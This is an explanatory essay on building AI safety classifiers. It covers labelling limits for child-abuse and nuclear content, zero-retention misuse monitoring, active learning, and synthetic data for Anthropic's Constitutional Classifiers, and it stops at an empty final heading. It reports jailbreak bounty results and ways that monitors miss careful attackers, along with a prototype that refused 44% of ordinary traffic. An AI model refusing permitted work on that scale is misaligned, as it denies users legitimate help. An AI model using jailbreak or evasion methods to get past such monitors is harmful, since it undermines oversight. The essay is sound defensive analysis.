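For many kinds of harm, an operator can buy more labels. But possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in most of the world, so a developer can't send them to freelance reviewers or publish them as a benchmark.

A developer can avoid using illegal abuse images by training one model to detect nudity and another to estimate age, both on legal images, and treating a high score on both as a sign of abuse. But Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* explains that such combinations miss abuse in which the child's face is hidden or the nudity isn't explicit. A classifier trained on real abuse images can learn those patterns. More nudity and age labels would make the two models more accurate at their own tasks, but neither task is detecting abuse.

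Researchers who study defences face the same restriction. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) examines whether removing pictures of children from an image generator's training data would stop it from producing abuse images. For ethical and legal reasons, the researchers tested this with a harmless substitute, "child wearing glasses". They trained generators on filtered data, then tried to make them produce pictures of children wearing glasses. Other researchers can legally repeat the experiment, but its results apply to abuse images only if a generator combines children with glasses in much the same way as it combines them with abuse. The best filtering method found 94% of the images of children, which would leave millions of such images in the billion-image datasets that developers commonly use.

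OpenAI instead worked with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit that already handles the material and runs the CyberTipline, a central hub for reports of child exploitation. NCMEC helped design the classifier, and the partnership let OpenAI train and evaluate it on access-controlled data from past cases, so OpenAI didn't have to start by finding abuse among ordinary uploads.

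The drawback is that the casework determines what the classifier can learn. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) notes that a small group of companies makes the overwhelming majority of reports to child safety hotlines, while thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing. Hotline figures therefore reflect how much abuse companies detect and report, not how much exists. The same probably applies to the images in the case files, so training on them has the same problem as learning only from flagged messages, but across a whole industry. If existing tools tend to miss a kind of abuse, the files are likely to contain few examples of it, and a classifier trained on them may miss it too.

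On the day of the release, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, which describes how the classifier works and how well it performs. ROOST, which had campaigned for such documents, calls it the first for any classifier of this material. ROOST is a partner as well as a commentator, because its free moderation tool, Coop, offers the classifier to other organisations. Camille François of ROOST also co-wrote the article by Rodriguez and colleagues.

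In offline tests, OpenAI scored the classifier on case data that it had kept out of training. These tests can measure recall because the evaluators know which images are abusive. But ROOST points out that precision in such tests can be very different from precision on real traffic. For example, a classifier that catches 80% of abusive images and wrongly flags one harmless image in 1,000 would have a precision of 99.9% on a test set that is half abusive. If one upload in 10,000 were abusive, its precision would be about 7%.

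Live tests deal with that problem but create another. OpenAI's comparison on user uploads shows that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse as under the old tool, which is what a 48% cut in flags with the same number of finds implies. It doesn't show how many abusive images both tools missed. Newsroom America also gives results from three early partners, each of which measured something different:

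| Partner | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images | Precision, for the most certain flags only |
| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | Enforcement, which also depends on the company's rules |
| SafetyKit | The classifier detected 90% of cases with sexualised drawings or animations of children | Recall, for one type of image |

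None of these results gives the share of all abusive uploads that the classifier catches. To measure that, reviewers would have to search unflagged uploads, which would be as expensive as random review and would expose them to added risk.

OpenAI's offline results also differ greatly by race. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5–90.3% for the other groups. It therefore missed about 39% of the images tagged as showing Black children and 10–16% of the others. If the test images resemble real ones, this signal is about 2.5 to 4 times as likely to miss abuse of Black children as abuse of children in the other groups.

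The gap may exist because the case files contain too few images of Black children, or because those images differ in some other way, such as quality or setting. The tags are also estimates, and Rodriguez and colleagues point out that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance. Errors in the tags could blur the gap or hide differences within a group, but they seem unlikely to explain a difference of more than 20 percentage points.

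A developer who found such a gap in a text filter could commission more examples from the group the filter served badly. OpenAI can't do that with abuse images. It depends on datasets from third parties, so NCMEC or another authorised holder would need to have suitable images and be able to share them. OpenAI could lower the threshold, which would catch more images from every group but also send more harmless images to reviewers. Rodriguez and colleagues suspect that other classifiers have similar biases. Nobody outside the companies can check, because no other developer of these classifiers has published a model card.

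According to ROOST, the card also reports that the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested it on video. OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarks of detection tools. Because almost nobody is allowed to hold the images, a shared benchmark for this material would probably have to run inside an authorised organisation, with developers submitting their classifiers and receiving only the scores.

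### Labels that depend on secrets

For questions about nuclear weapons, the people who know the right label may not be allowed to explain it. A question about uranium could come from a physics student or someone working on a bomb, and some of the knowledge that would help tell them apart is classified.

Anthropic built a classifier for worrying nuclear-related conversations with help from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA prepared the list at a security classification level that allowed it to share the contents with Anthropic, which built the classifier from it.

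Testing the classifier was awkward because NNSA couldn't show Anthropic classified information and Anthropic couldn't show NNSA its users' conversations. The obvious test set would have been real conversations labelled by NNSA experts, but neither side could produce that alone. Anthropic instead used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of synthetic ones, some concerning and some benign. It ran the classifier on them and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

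The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and wrongly flagged none of the benign ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. All the errors were misses, which made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the concerning ones, so about 73% of the test prompts must have been concerning (3.8 / 5.2).

That leaves few benign prompts on which to test for false alarms. Even if there were 500 prompts in total, only about 135 would be benign. Zero false positives among 135 is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 2%. Conversations about reactors, medical isotopes and nuclear history must far outnumber attempts to build a weapon, so at a 2% false positive rate, false alarms could easily outnumber real cases. If Anthropic reused prompts across rounds of refinement, the final score may also be better than it would be on fresh prompts.

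Anthropic then ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's live traffic. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A system that summarises and reviews several flagged conversations together correctly classified them as harmless. The synthetic benign prompts had evidently not prepared the classifier for discussions of the news, which are a common reason to mention nuclear weapons.

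The evidence that the classifier catches real misuse is weaker. Anthropic reports that it flagged test prompts from the company's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This was a fair blind test of whether it worked in production. But the red-teamers wrote their prompts to be concerning, and these may be more like the synthetic prompts than like a careful weapons engineer's questions. If such an engineer avoided every sign on NNSA's list, Anthropic's reviewers might not recognise the conversation as harmful even if they read it. NNSA's experts might recognise it, but they don't see the traffic.

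More money could buy more synthetic prompts and more hours of NNSA's time, but showing the same reviewer both the classified knowledge and the private conversations would still require permission.

### Conversations that the provider does not keep

Privacy agreements also keep conversations away from reviewers, for good reason. Banks, hospitals and law firms often handle information that only certain people may see, so many businesses buy AI services under "zero data retention" agreements. Anthropic says that under its version it doesn't store a customer's inputs or outputs, except as needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. It does keep the results of its safety classifiers.

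A stored classifier result is nearly useless as a label without its conversation. Anthropic can count how often the classifier flagged a customer's traffic, but reviewers can't check whether the flags were right. Developers also can't use the conversation to train or test a later classifier.

Anthropic tightened this arrangement when it released its Mythos-class models, which include Claude Fable 5. From 9 June 2026 it kept their prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform, even for customers who previously had zero retention. Anthropic explains in *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one gets through. A small group of approved reviewers could read conversations that the system had flagged for potential serious harm, using software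 that prevented them from copying or exporting anything.

Under this rule a person could at least check a flag against the text. But many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use models that came with data retention. Anthropic had also acknowledged in a risk report that the rule could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. In August, OpenAI began testing a zero-retention system with customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The system looks for patterns of misuse across related conversations and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal, without revealing the prompts or replies behind it.

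Anthropic announced its own alternative on 1 September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a system that Anthropic designed with more than 100 customers. The customer can store conversations in its cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Automated monitoring analyses a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen a customer's login details. Flags go straight to the customer, whose staff investigate them. Customers can adopt the storage, the keys and the fully automated review separately.

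The public beta followed in November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that when the monitoring software detects a possible threat, it creates a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or responses. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies can't review the conversations, and nobody may use them to train models or classifiers.

The new system solves much of the detection problem, since a monitor can again connect requests that look harmless on their own. Anthropic acknowledges that a human reviewer still adds value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives, but under this arrangement the reviewer works for the customer. Anthropic doesn't get the label, or learn whether its monitor was right, unless the customer reports the reviewer's verdict.

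Losing access to business customers' data harms measurement more than training, because Anthropic says it has never trained on that data without explicit permission. Security teams at banks and software companies do the kind of legitimate work that cybersecurity classifiers are most likely to mistake for an attack. If reviewers see mainly consumer conversations, they may underestimate how often the classifiers interfere with professionals' work.

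The customer's reviewers may also produce better labels than Anthropic's could. A bank's security team can find out whether an employee who asked for an exploit was running an authorised test, which can't be determined from the text of the request. So the organisations with the best-informed verdicts on such requests have no classifier to train.

Customers could report how many flags were correct without disclosing any conversations. If enough did, Anthropic could estimate the monitor's precision, though not its recall. Customers with serious incidents to hide might be less willing to report, which would bias the estimate. To correct the monitor's mistakes, Anthropic would still need examples it could read, either from conversations it is allowed to keep or written for the purpose by people and models.

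## Choosing which examples to send to reviewers

Even where an operator may read its users' conversations, reviewers can label only a tiny share of them. Active learning uses the current classifier's scores to decide which ones. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, set out a loop for news headlines that developers still follow today:

1. Train a first classifier on whatever labelled examples exist.
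2. Score every message in a pool of unlabelled traffic.
3. Use the scores to select a batch of messages.
4. Have reviewers label the batch, and add it to the training set.
5. Retrain the classifier on all the labels and go back to step 2.

The loop ends when the budget runs out or new labels stop improving the classifier. Active-learning methods differ mainly in step 3.

Write *p*(*x*) for the score, between 0 and 1, that the classifier gives message *x*. Uncertainty sampling, the rule that Lewis and Gale proposed, selects the message whose score is closest to 0.5:

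*x*\* = argmin |*p*(*x*) − 0.5|

Here "argmin" means the message for which the quantity is smallest, and "argmax" the one for which it is largest. Sampling from high scores selects the message that looks most harmful:

*x*\* = argmax *p*(*x*)

Diversity sampling ignores the scores and looks for messages unlike any that reviewers have already labelled. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, define the ideal batch as the one that leaves no message in the pool far from a labelled example. Finding that batch exactly takes too much computing, so developers usually pick one message at a time:

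*x*\* = argmax min *d*(*x*, *z*), with the minimum taken over all labelled examples *z*

The distance *d* measures how differently the classifier represents two messages internally. Each message counts as labelled as soon as the rule picks it, so the next pick must differ from it too.

### One round on ten messages

Suppose a cybersecurity classifier has learned from a few requests about malware and web servers, and reviewers have time to label two of the ten messages in the pool. All the figures are invented. A keylogger is a program that records what someone types.

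| Message | Score | Distance to nearest labelled example | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write ransomware for Windows | 0.98 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Write ransomware for Linux | 0.96 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Write an exploit for this bug | 0.81 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Debug my keylogger | 0.53 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Explain how this keylogger works | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Patch this bug | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Make a water plant's gauges show false readings | 0.04 | 0.80 | 1 |
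| Sort this spreadsheet | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Translate this birthday card | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Suggest a lentil soup | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0 |

Uncertainty sampling picks the two keylogger requests. Anthropic's policy for Fable 5 prohibits debugging malware but allows taking it apart, so these two labels would help the classifier learn a distinction it can't yet make. Sampling from high scores picks the two ransomware requests. Both are harmful, as the classifier already predicts, so their labels add little.

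Diversity sampling picks the soup request first. The birthday card is more similar to the soup request than to anything about malware, so its distance falls, and the water plant message is picked next. The label on the soup request is wasted, but the label on the water plant message reveals a kind of harm that the classifier scored at 0.04. In real traffic, harmful messages are much rarer than in this pool, so most of the unfamiliar messages would be harmless, like the soup request.

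Developers can also combine rules. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, notes that uncertainty sampling tends to pick unusual messages that reveal little about others. One remedy is to multiply a message's uncertainty by its average similarity to the rest of the pool. This makes sense for improving accuracy on ordinary traffic, but it could keep a new kind of attack away from reviewers, because the first examples would also be unusual.

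### Starting with almost no positives

Uncertainty sampling works only if the first classifier can already roughly separate harmful messages from harmless ones. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 500 has about a 95% chance of containing no harmful messages. A classifier trained on such a sample has only harmless examples to learn from, so a score near 0.5 would give reviewers no information about harm.

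Lewis and Gale got around this by starting each classifier with three known positives. They tested it on about 319,000 headlines, looking for topics that made up between 0.07% and 0.49% of them. For most topics, fewer than 1,000 selected labels produced a classifier as good as one trained on 100,000 or more random labels. The largest reduction in labels was 500-fold, but the comparison probably overstates the benefit of active learning. For six of the ten topics, training on every headline gave worse results than training on the 999 selected ones, which suggests that the training method handled large datasets badly. When the three starting positives were unrepresentative, the loop took many rounds to find more.

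A developer can look for the first positive examples with a keyword search. *From Selection to Generation* (2025), a survey of active learning with language models, describes having a model label or write the starting set instead. Either method can favour some kinds of harm over others, in ways that are hard to predict. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) gives the example of searching for news about contraception. "The pill" is too ambiguous to be a useful keyword, while "birth control" looks precise but mostly finds articles with a Catholic perspective. Developers usually don't know which articles are missing, so they can't search for them.

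Rarity also increases the computation needed to score messages. When harmful and harmless messages are about equally common, a developer can score a small random sample and pick the ones the classifier is least certain about. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) points out that this fails when positive examples are very rare, because a small sample probably contains no uncertain examples. The developer then has to run the classifier on far more traffic to save reviewers' time.

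The harmless messages that reviewers label along the way still have some value. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares small probes trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives with probes trained on many more negatives. The extra negatives raised recall on a dataset of spam emails by about 9 percentage points when there were 1–10 positives, but by only 1.5 points when there were 50–150. They also slightly lowered recall on spam text messages, which the probes had not seen in training.

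### OpenAI's moderation pipeline

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI combined uncertainty sampling, selection of high-scoring examples and random sampling to build a classifier for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Only 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm, and 0.017% contained hateful threats.

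Each round began with a large random sample of real traffic, in which OpenAI masked personal information. After the latest classifier scored the sample, OpenAI selected some messages at random, so that part of the training set would still resemble real traffic. It took others at random from those that scored above a threshold for some category, and the rest from those with scores closest to 0.5. Finally, it used the messages' metadata to adjust the mix so that large groups wouldn't crowd out small ones. A group with 100 times as many messages as another got only ten times the weight.

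The researchers compared this method with random sampling alone. Both versions started from 6,000 labelled public examples and ran for three rounds. In each round, the researchers scored 500,000 messages from real traffic and sent about 2,000 to reviewers. About 40% of the actively selected messages broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of the random ones.

The share of positive examples rose by a factor of 10 to 22, depending on the category. For self-harm, it rose from 0.09% to 1.85%, or from about 2 examples per 2,000 labels to 37. For hateful threats, it rose from 0.03% to 0.67%, which would cut the cost of finding one from about $1,700 to $75 at the illustrative $0.50 a label. The classifiers trained on these labels also improved more in every category than those trained on random samples.

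Even with a 22-fold gain, 2,000 labels would yield only about 13 hateful threats. Markov and colleagues report that some subcategories still had very few examples after several rounds, so they had a language model write more. Their experiment doesn't show how much each selection rule contributed. They hadn't tried diversity sampling because it needed too much computing.

OpenAI chose which labels to double-check in a similar way. Agreement on random messages means little when harm is rare, so for each category, auditors checked ten examples that annotators had labelled harmful and ten that the classifier had scored above 0.5. The high-scoring examples can reveal harm that annotators missed, but only if the classifier caught it.

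OpenAI still describes much the same process. Its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) says the company built the training set through a continuous loop of real data with identifying details removed, active learning, expert annotation and targeted synthetic data, and refers readers to the 2022 paper for details. But it covers a moderation model from September 2024, so it is weaker evidence about how OpenAI trains the filters around its newest models.

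### Google's pairs of confusing ads

Google has used a different selection rule to find unsafe ads. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) illustrates the rule with clickbait, which makes up less than 1% of ads in Google's traffic. A language model first labels a large pool of ads using a written description of clickbait and at most a few examples. It misses much of the clickbait at this stage.

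Software then clusters the ads labelled "clickbait" and the ads labelled "benign" separately, by similarity. If a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the model has probably given different labels to very similar ads. The software finds the closest pairs with opposite labels in each overlap and sends them to experts. If there are too many pairs for the budget, it prioritises those that cover more of the pool. This way, the experts see confusing examples from many parts of the pool, whereas plain uncertainty sampling might send them 100 versions of one ad.

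Google randomly divides the experts' labels into two sets, one for training the model further and one for testing it. The process repeats until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with one another, or until its agreement stops improving. Google measures agreement with Cohen's kappa because kappa doesn't require every ad to have one correct label.

Krause and Chang tested the method on an easier task and a harder one, using two small Gemini models with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained the same models on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels, roughly 95% of them benign. The method used about 400 training labels and 250 test labels over six rounds for the easier task, and about 250 training labels and 150 test labels over five rounds for the harder one.

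| Model | Task | Kappa with 100,000 crowd labels | Kappa with selected expert labels | Kappa between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters | Easier | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 1.8 billion parameters | Harder | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| 3.25 billion parameters | Easier | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 3.25 billion parameters | Harder | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The larger model's agreement with experts rose by 55–65%. The smaller model barely improved, but it matched its earlier performance with a few hundred labels instead of 100,000. Every model stopped improving while its agreement with the experts was still well below their agreement with one another. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to larger models that Google uses in production.

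The experiment changed both how the ads were selected and who labeled them. The selection was better, but the new labels also came from experts, and the crowd's labels had agreed with the experts' only moderately (kappa of 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one). A third set of models, trained on a few hundred randomly chosen ads with expert labels, would have shown how much the selection itself contributed. The test ads also came from the selected pairs, so the models' kappas measure performance on confusing ads and may be quite different on ordinary ones.

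The cost also falls by less than the number of labels. Two experts rated each example, so at the illustrative $25 a label, the 650 examples for the easier task would cost $32,500, compared with $50,000 for 100,000 crowd labels at $0.50 each. Needing fewer examples may help more when a policy changes, because experts can recheck 650 examples much sooner than a crowd can relabel 100,000. Google has also tried handling new kinds of violation by giving a language model relevant labelled examples in its prompt. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that this let the company start enforcing against those violations within days.

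### Copying one label to a whole cluster

If many items are nearly identical, reviewers can label one and copy the decision to the rest, which is called label propagation. Qiao, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, used this method to find sexual content in image ads. They started with 400 million images collected over 30 days. Filters picked out images that resembled known violations, came from accounts with past violations or, in some cases, got high scores from older classifiers. After removing duplicates and sampling for variety, they had about 400,000 images left.

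The reviewer at this stage was a language model that policy experts had prepared using a small labelled dataset. Copying its decisions to similar images doubled the number of ads labelled as violations. The whole system found about twice as many violating images as an older model, with higher precision. It helped cut views of violating image ads by more than 15%.

Copying labels also spreads mistakes. If the reviewer mislabels the image chosen from a cluster of 1,000, the training set gains 1,000 wrong labels. The risk is lowest for near-duplicates, and Qiao and colleagues copied labels only among those. It would be much higher for chatbot prompts grouped by subject, since "debug my keylogger" and "explain how this keylogger works" could easily end up in the same cluster.

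Context can also change the same item's label. *Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes ads that are offensive only when shown for particular searches. For example, an ad for a "Night Out Dress" is harmless until it appears for the search "dresses for 8-year-old graduation". Copying one label to every appearance of the ad would therefore mislabel some of them.

Kumar and colleagues used propagation to find candidates for review instead. They started from ads that people had labelled offensive, spread the label to ads with similar images and landing pages, and looked among the results for borderline pairs of searches and ads. People then labelled several thousand of these pairs. The researchers also sampled ads that existing filters had rejected, because a classifier trained only on ads that got through would have no examples of the kinds of offensive content those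 filters catch. In a live test, as judged by another model, the finished system cut offensive pairs by more than 80% without raising the false positive rate. The selection method accounts for only part of that reduction, because the system also used a larger model and millions of machine-written labels.

### Harm that scores as safe

In the ten-message pool, neither uncertainty sampling nor sampling from high scores would pick the water plant request. Unless reviewers label something similar, later classifiers will probably give such requests low scores too, so the loop can run for many rounds without correcting the mistake. *DEUCE* (2025) calls this the missed cluster effect and traces its discovery in text classification to 2006.

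Silcock and Löwe measured the effect on 39,565 social media comments. They trained classifiers to find hate speech against religious groups, which made up about 1.3% of the comments. The starting set had 50 hateful comments, all against Muslims, and 50 other comments. Over ten rounds, each selection rule chose another 1,000 comments for labelling. They then measured how much hate speech the final classifiers found, averaged over 25 runs.

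| Selection rule | Recall, hate against Muslims | Recall, hate against other religious groups |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 49% | 17% |
| Uncertainty sampling | 10% | 2% |
| Diversity sampling (Sener and Savarese) | 30% | 16% |
| Discriminative active learning | 53% | 55% |

Discriminative active learning trains a second classifier to tell labelled comments from unlabelled ones, then selects those that look least like the labelled set. It chose an average of 101 hateful comments, 94 of them against groups missing from the starting set. Uncertainty sampling chose 69, and only 39% of those were against the missing groups, though these groups were the targets of 64% of the hateful comments left in the pool.

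The biased start doesn't explain all of uncertainty sampling's poor results. The method also found little hate against Muslims, and it still found only 5% of the hate speech when the researchers started with examples from every group. Discriminative active learning, like every other method on this task, had a precision below 20%, so most comments it flagged were harmless.

A single overall score can hide differences between methods. F1, which combines precision and recall, was 0.13 for random sampling and 0.16 for discriminative active learning, and neither was significantly worse than the best method's 0.18. But recall on the missing groups was 17% for random sampling and 55% for discriminative active learning.

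The same experiment on news articles had a very different result. The starting set contained world news but no sports, and every active-learning method found 86–91% of the sports articles, compared with 56% for random sampling. Silcock and Löwe suggest that a few labels were enough because sports articles are easy to recognise. Jailbreaks are probably closer to the hate speech case, since attackers deliberately make them hard to recognise.

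Random sampling, which OpenAI included in its pipeline, can reach any kind of harm. But if a kind makes up 0.017% of traffic, as hateful threats did, 1,000 random messages have about a 16% chance of including at least one example. Setting aside part of the budget for messages unlike the labelled set seems more promising, although the poor result for Sener and Savarese's rule shows that not every measure of difference works.

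### When the labelled set stops resembling traffic

Active learning deliberately collects far more harmful examples than traffic contains. About 40% of Google's selected ads were violations, compared with under 1% of ads in traffic. A classifier trained on such a set can learn that harm is common, which makes its scores too high to read as probabilities. If the only difference were the proportion of harmful examples, a developer could correct the scores:

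odds in traffic = odds from the score × (odds of harm in traffic / odds of harm in the training set)

A score of 0.83 means odds of about 4.9 to 1. If 40% of the training set is harmful but only 1% of traffic is, the formula multiplies these odds by (1/99) / (40/60), or about 0.015. This lowers the chance that the message is harmful from 83% to about 7%. The formula is only approximate, because active learning also selects harmful and harmless messages that are unusually confusing. The operator therefore needs a separate random sample of traffic to set the threshold or estimate error rates.

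A classifier can also learn false clues from an unrepresentative training set. OpenAI's red-teamers found that its 2022 classifier gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" symbol. Markov and colleagues think this happened because many of the hateful examples came from academic datasets of short tweets. Active learning can cause a similar problem if a batch contains many harmful messages that share a phrase and few harmless messages that contain it.

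### Bad labels on difficult examples

Active learning often selects the examples that reviewers find hardest to label. The selected examples also make up a large share of a small training set, and one wrong label among 400 is the same proportion as 250 among 100,000. Krause and Chang report that Google's method reliably beats crowdsourced data only when the experts' kappa is above 0.8. The larger model still improved on the harder task, where kappa was 0.78, so the threshold is probably best treated as a rule of thumb.

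A more powerful model doesn't necessarily fix bad labels. Kumar and colleagues found that the quality of human labels limited how good their earlier classifier for offensive ads could get. The deeper models they tried often became more confident in wrong answers.

Some labelling mistakes are easy to find. Markov and colleagues regularly split their training set in half, trained a model on each half, and used each model to score the half it hadn't been trained on. They marked an example as suspect if the model's prediction differed from its label. They then checked some of the suspect examples, and sent the whole suspect group back for relabelling if more than 30% of those they checked had wrong labels.

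When qualified reviewers really do disagree about a type of message and are evenly split, training on their labels pushes its score towards 0.5. Uncertainty sampling selects messages with scores near 0.5, so the operator can keep paying for reviews of messages that more votes will not settle. The operator would do better to take these messages out of the pool and ask its policy staff to decide the rule.

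## Generating training examples with language models

Active learning can only select from messages that users have already sent. If almost nobody asks about a harm, or the developer isn't allowed to keep the messages, a language model can write the examples instead. OpenAI improved its 2022 moderation classifier partly by supplementing real traffic with 69,000 synthetic examples. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which filter weapons questions, rely mostly on synthetic text.

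### From written rules to a filter

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the original pipeline, using chemical weapons as the main example:

1. Write a constitution, with rules in ordinary language for both harmful and harmless content.
2. Have a "helpful-only" model, which lacks the usual training to refuse, write queries for every category in the rules, then harmful and harmless replies to them. Use another model to remove any refusals.
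3. Multiply the examples by translating, paraphrasing and reformatting them, and by adding known jailbreaks. Each new version keeps the label of the original.
4. Add a pool of ordinary harmless text. Anthropic got this from outside contractors, not from its users.
5. Train one classifier on prompts and another on replies. The second estimates, after every token, whether the full reply will turn out to be harmful.
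6. Choose the thresholds that catch the most jailbreaks within set limits on false alarms. One limit allowed at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on longer WildChat conversations.

The rules for harmless content cover household chemicals and school chemistry, but also fake IDs and counterfeit money. The classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons content, so a request for a fake ID is a negative example, like the scam message in the cybersecurity data.

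The paper's two main results come from different systems. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early prototype, and about 183 took an active part. The company offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying. None of their 113 reports described a method that got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which made it far too strict to deploy.

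The researchers then expanded the harmless rules, generated more data, reset the thresholds and switched to a smaller underlying model. They tested this version with automated attacks, including kinds left out of the training data. It blocked over 95% of the attacks, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38% of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The researchers also replayed some of the human attacks against classifiers built with the improved method. Fewer succeeded, but people had designed those attacks to beat the prototype and might have found others that worked against the new version.

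| System | Attacks | Result | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | People, about 4,720 hours | No report answered all ten questions | About 44% |
| Improved version, 2025 | Automated | Over 95% blocked | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Successor, January 2026 | People, about 1,736 hours | One high-risk vulnerability | 0.05% |

The successor kept the synthetic data and mainly changed how the classifiers work. Cunningham and colleagues put the exchange classifier behind a probe that needs little compute. The combined system used about a fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier alone, and 3.5% of the older pair's. If the older pair still added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, the new system would add less than 1%.

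When the researchers rebuilt the older pair of classifiers for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic. Most of the drop in refusals from 0.38% must therefore have come from something other than the new design, such as different rules, thresholds or traffic. The red-team results also depend on who is attacking. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version of the system, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

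### Where a synthetic label comes from

A synthetic pipeline sets the label before the text is written, whereas a reviewer labels a message after reading it. The developer tells a model to write a harmful request, and the software stores the output with the label 1 (harmful). That label is correct only if the model followed the instruction.

A model asked to write harmful examples sometimes refuses. If a developer requests 10,000 harmful replies and 5% are refusals, the training set gains 500 harmless texts labelled harmful. A classifier trained on them may block refusals. Even helpful-only models occasionally refuse or go off topic, and Sharma and colleagues found that filtering out such replies was crucial.

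A model asked to write harmless examples can also produce ones that are too close to the harmful category. Sharma and colleagues used automated red-teaming to generate extra attacks, along with harmless queries on related subjects. In early experiments for the improved version, the harmless queries were so similar to the forbidden categories that they added noise to the labels. The researchers left all the automated red-teaming data out of that version, even though it had helped the prototype.

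Translations and paraphrases get their labels from the original text, so they carry the same risk as copying one label to a whole cluster. The pool of harmless examples relies on a different assumption, that text from a trusted source is safe.

Some labels are even further removed from the written rule. To train their probe, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the original labels of 0 and 1 with scores from a larger classifier that had been trained on the synthetic data. The probe performed about as well with either kind of label, which means that the larger classifier's scores did little to correct whatever mistakes the original labels contained.

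### Hard negatives and matched pairs

A model asked for harmful and harmless prompts tends to write two sets that differ in obvious ways, such as their vocabulary. The developer can prevent this by asking for pairs that share a topic and most of their words. Suppose a tutoring service wants to block requests for help with cheating:

| Prompt | Label | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Write an essay on the French Revolution that I can hand in as my own without the plagiarism checker catching it | 1 | Harmful |
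| Write advice for teachers on pupils who hand in an essay on the French Revolution as their own without the plagiarism checker catching it | 0 | Hard negative |
| Write a short timeline of the French Revolution | 0 | Everyday |

With 100 prompts like the first and 100 like the third, a classifier could score 100% by flagging every mention of a plagiarism checker. If the developer adds 100 prompts like the second, that shortcut would wrongly flag half of the 200 harmless prompts. The classifier then has to learn a better clue, such as what the user wants the essay for.

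*HaloGuard 1.0* applies this method on a large scale. Of its 1,259,451 records, 35.0% are harmful, 47.9% are harmless examples near a boundary (hard negatives), and 17.2% are everyday prompts. Every harmful subcategory in its rules must have a harmless counterpart, written from one of nine legitimate angles, such as history, law or journalism. The developers keep each pair together because, if one half were in the training set and the other in the test set, the classifier could score well or badly just by recognising the topic.

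The same principle applies to any other feature that might reveal the label. An early version of the dataset included translations of only the harmful prompts. The resulting classifier scored the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly harmful, because it had learned to associate Chinese script with harm. The developers now translate both the harmful and the harmless prompt in each pair, and give them the same role-play framing and formatting.

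The best evidence that such examples matter comes from Sharma and colleagues, who trained classifiers with and without the data generated from the harmless rules, keeping the general pool of harmless text in both cases. Including the rule-based data improved robustness to jailbreaks by over 40%. Training on harmless lookalikes helps catch attacks because a classifier that gives them high scores needs a high threshold to avoid false alarms, which lets more attacks through.

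Matched pairs only work if the text contains the difference, so they can't help with the penetration tester's request for an exploit.

### Checking what the generator wrote

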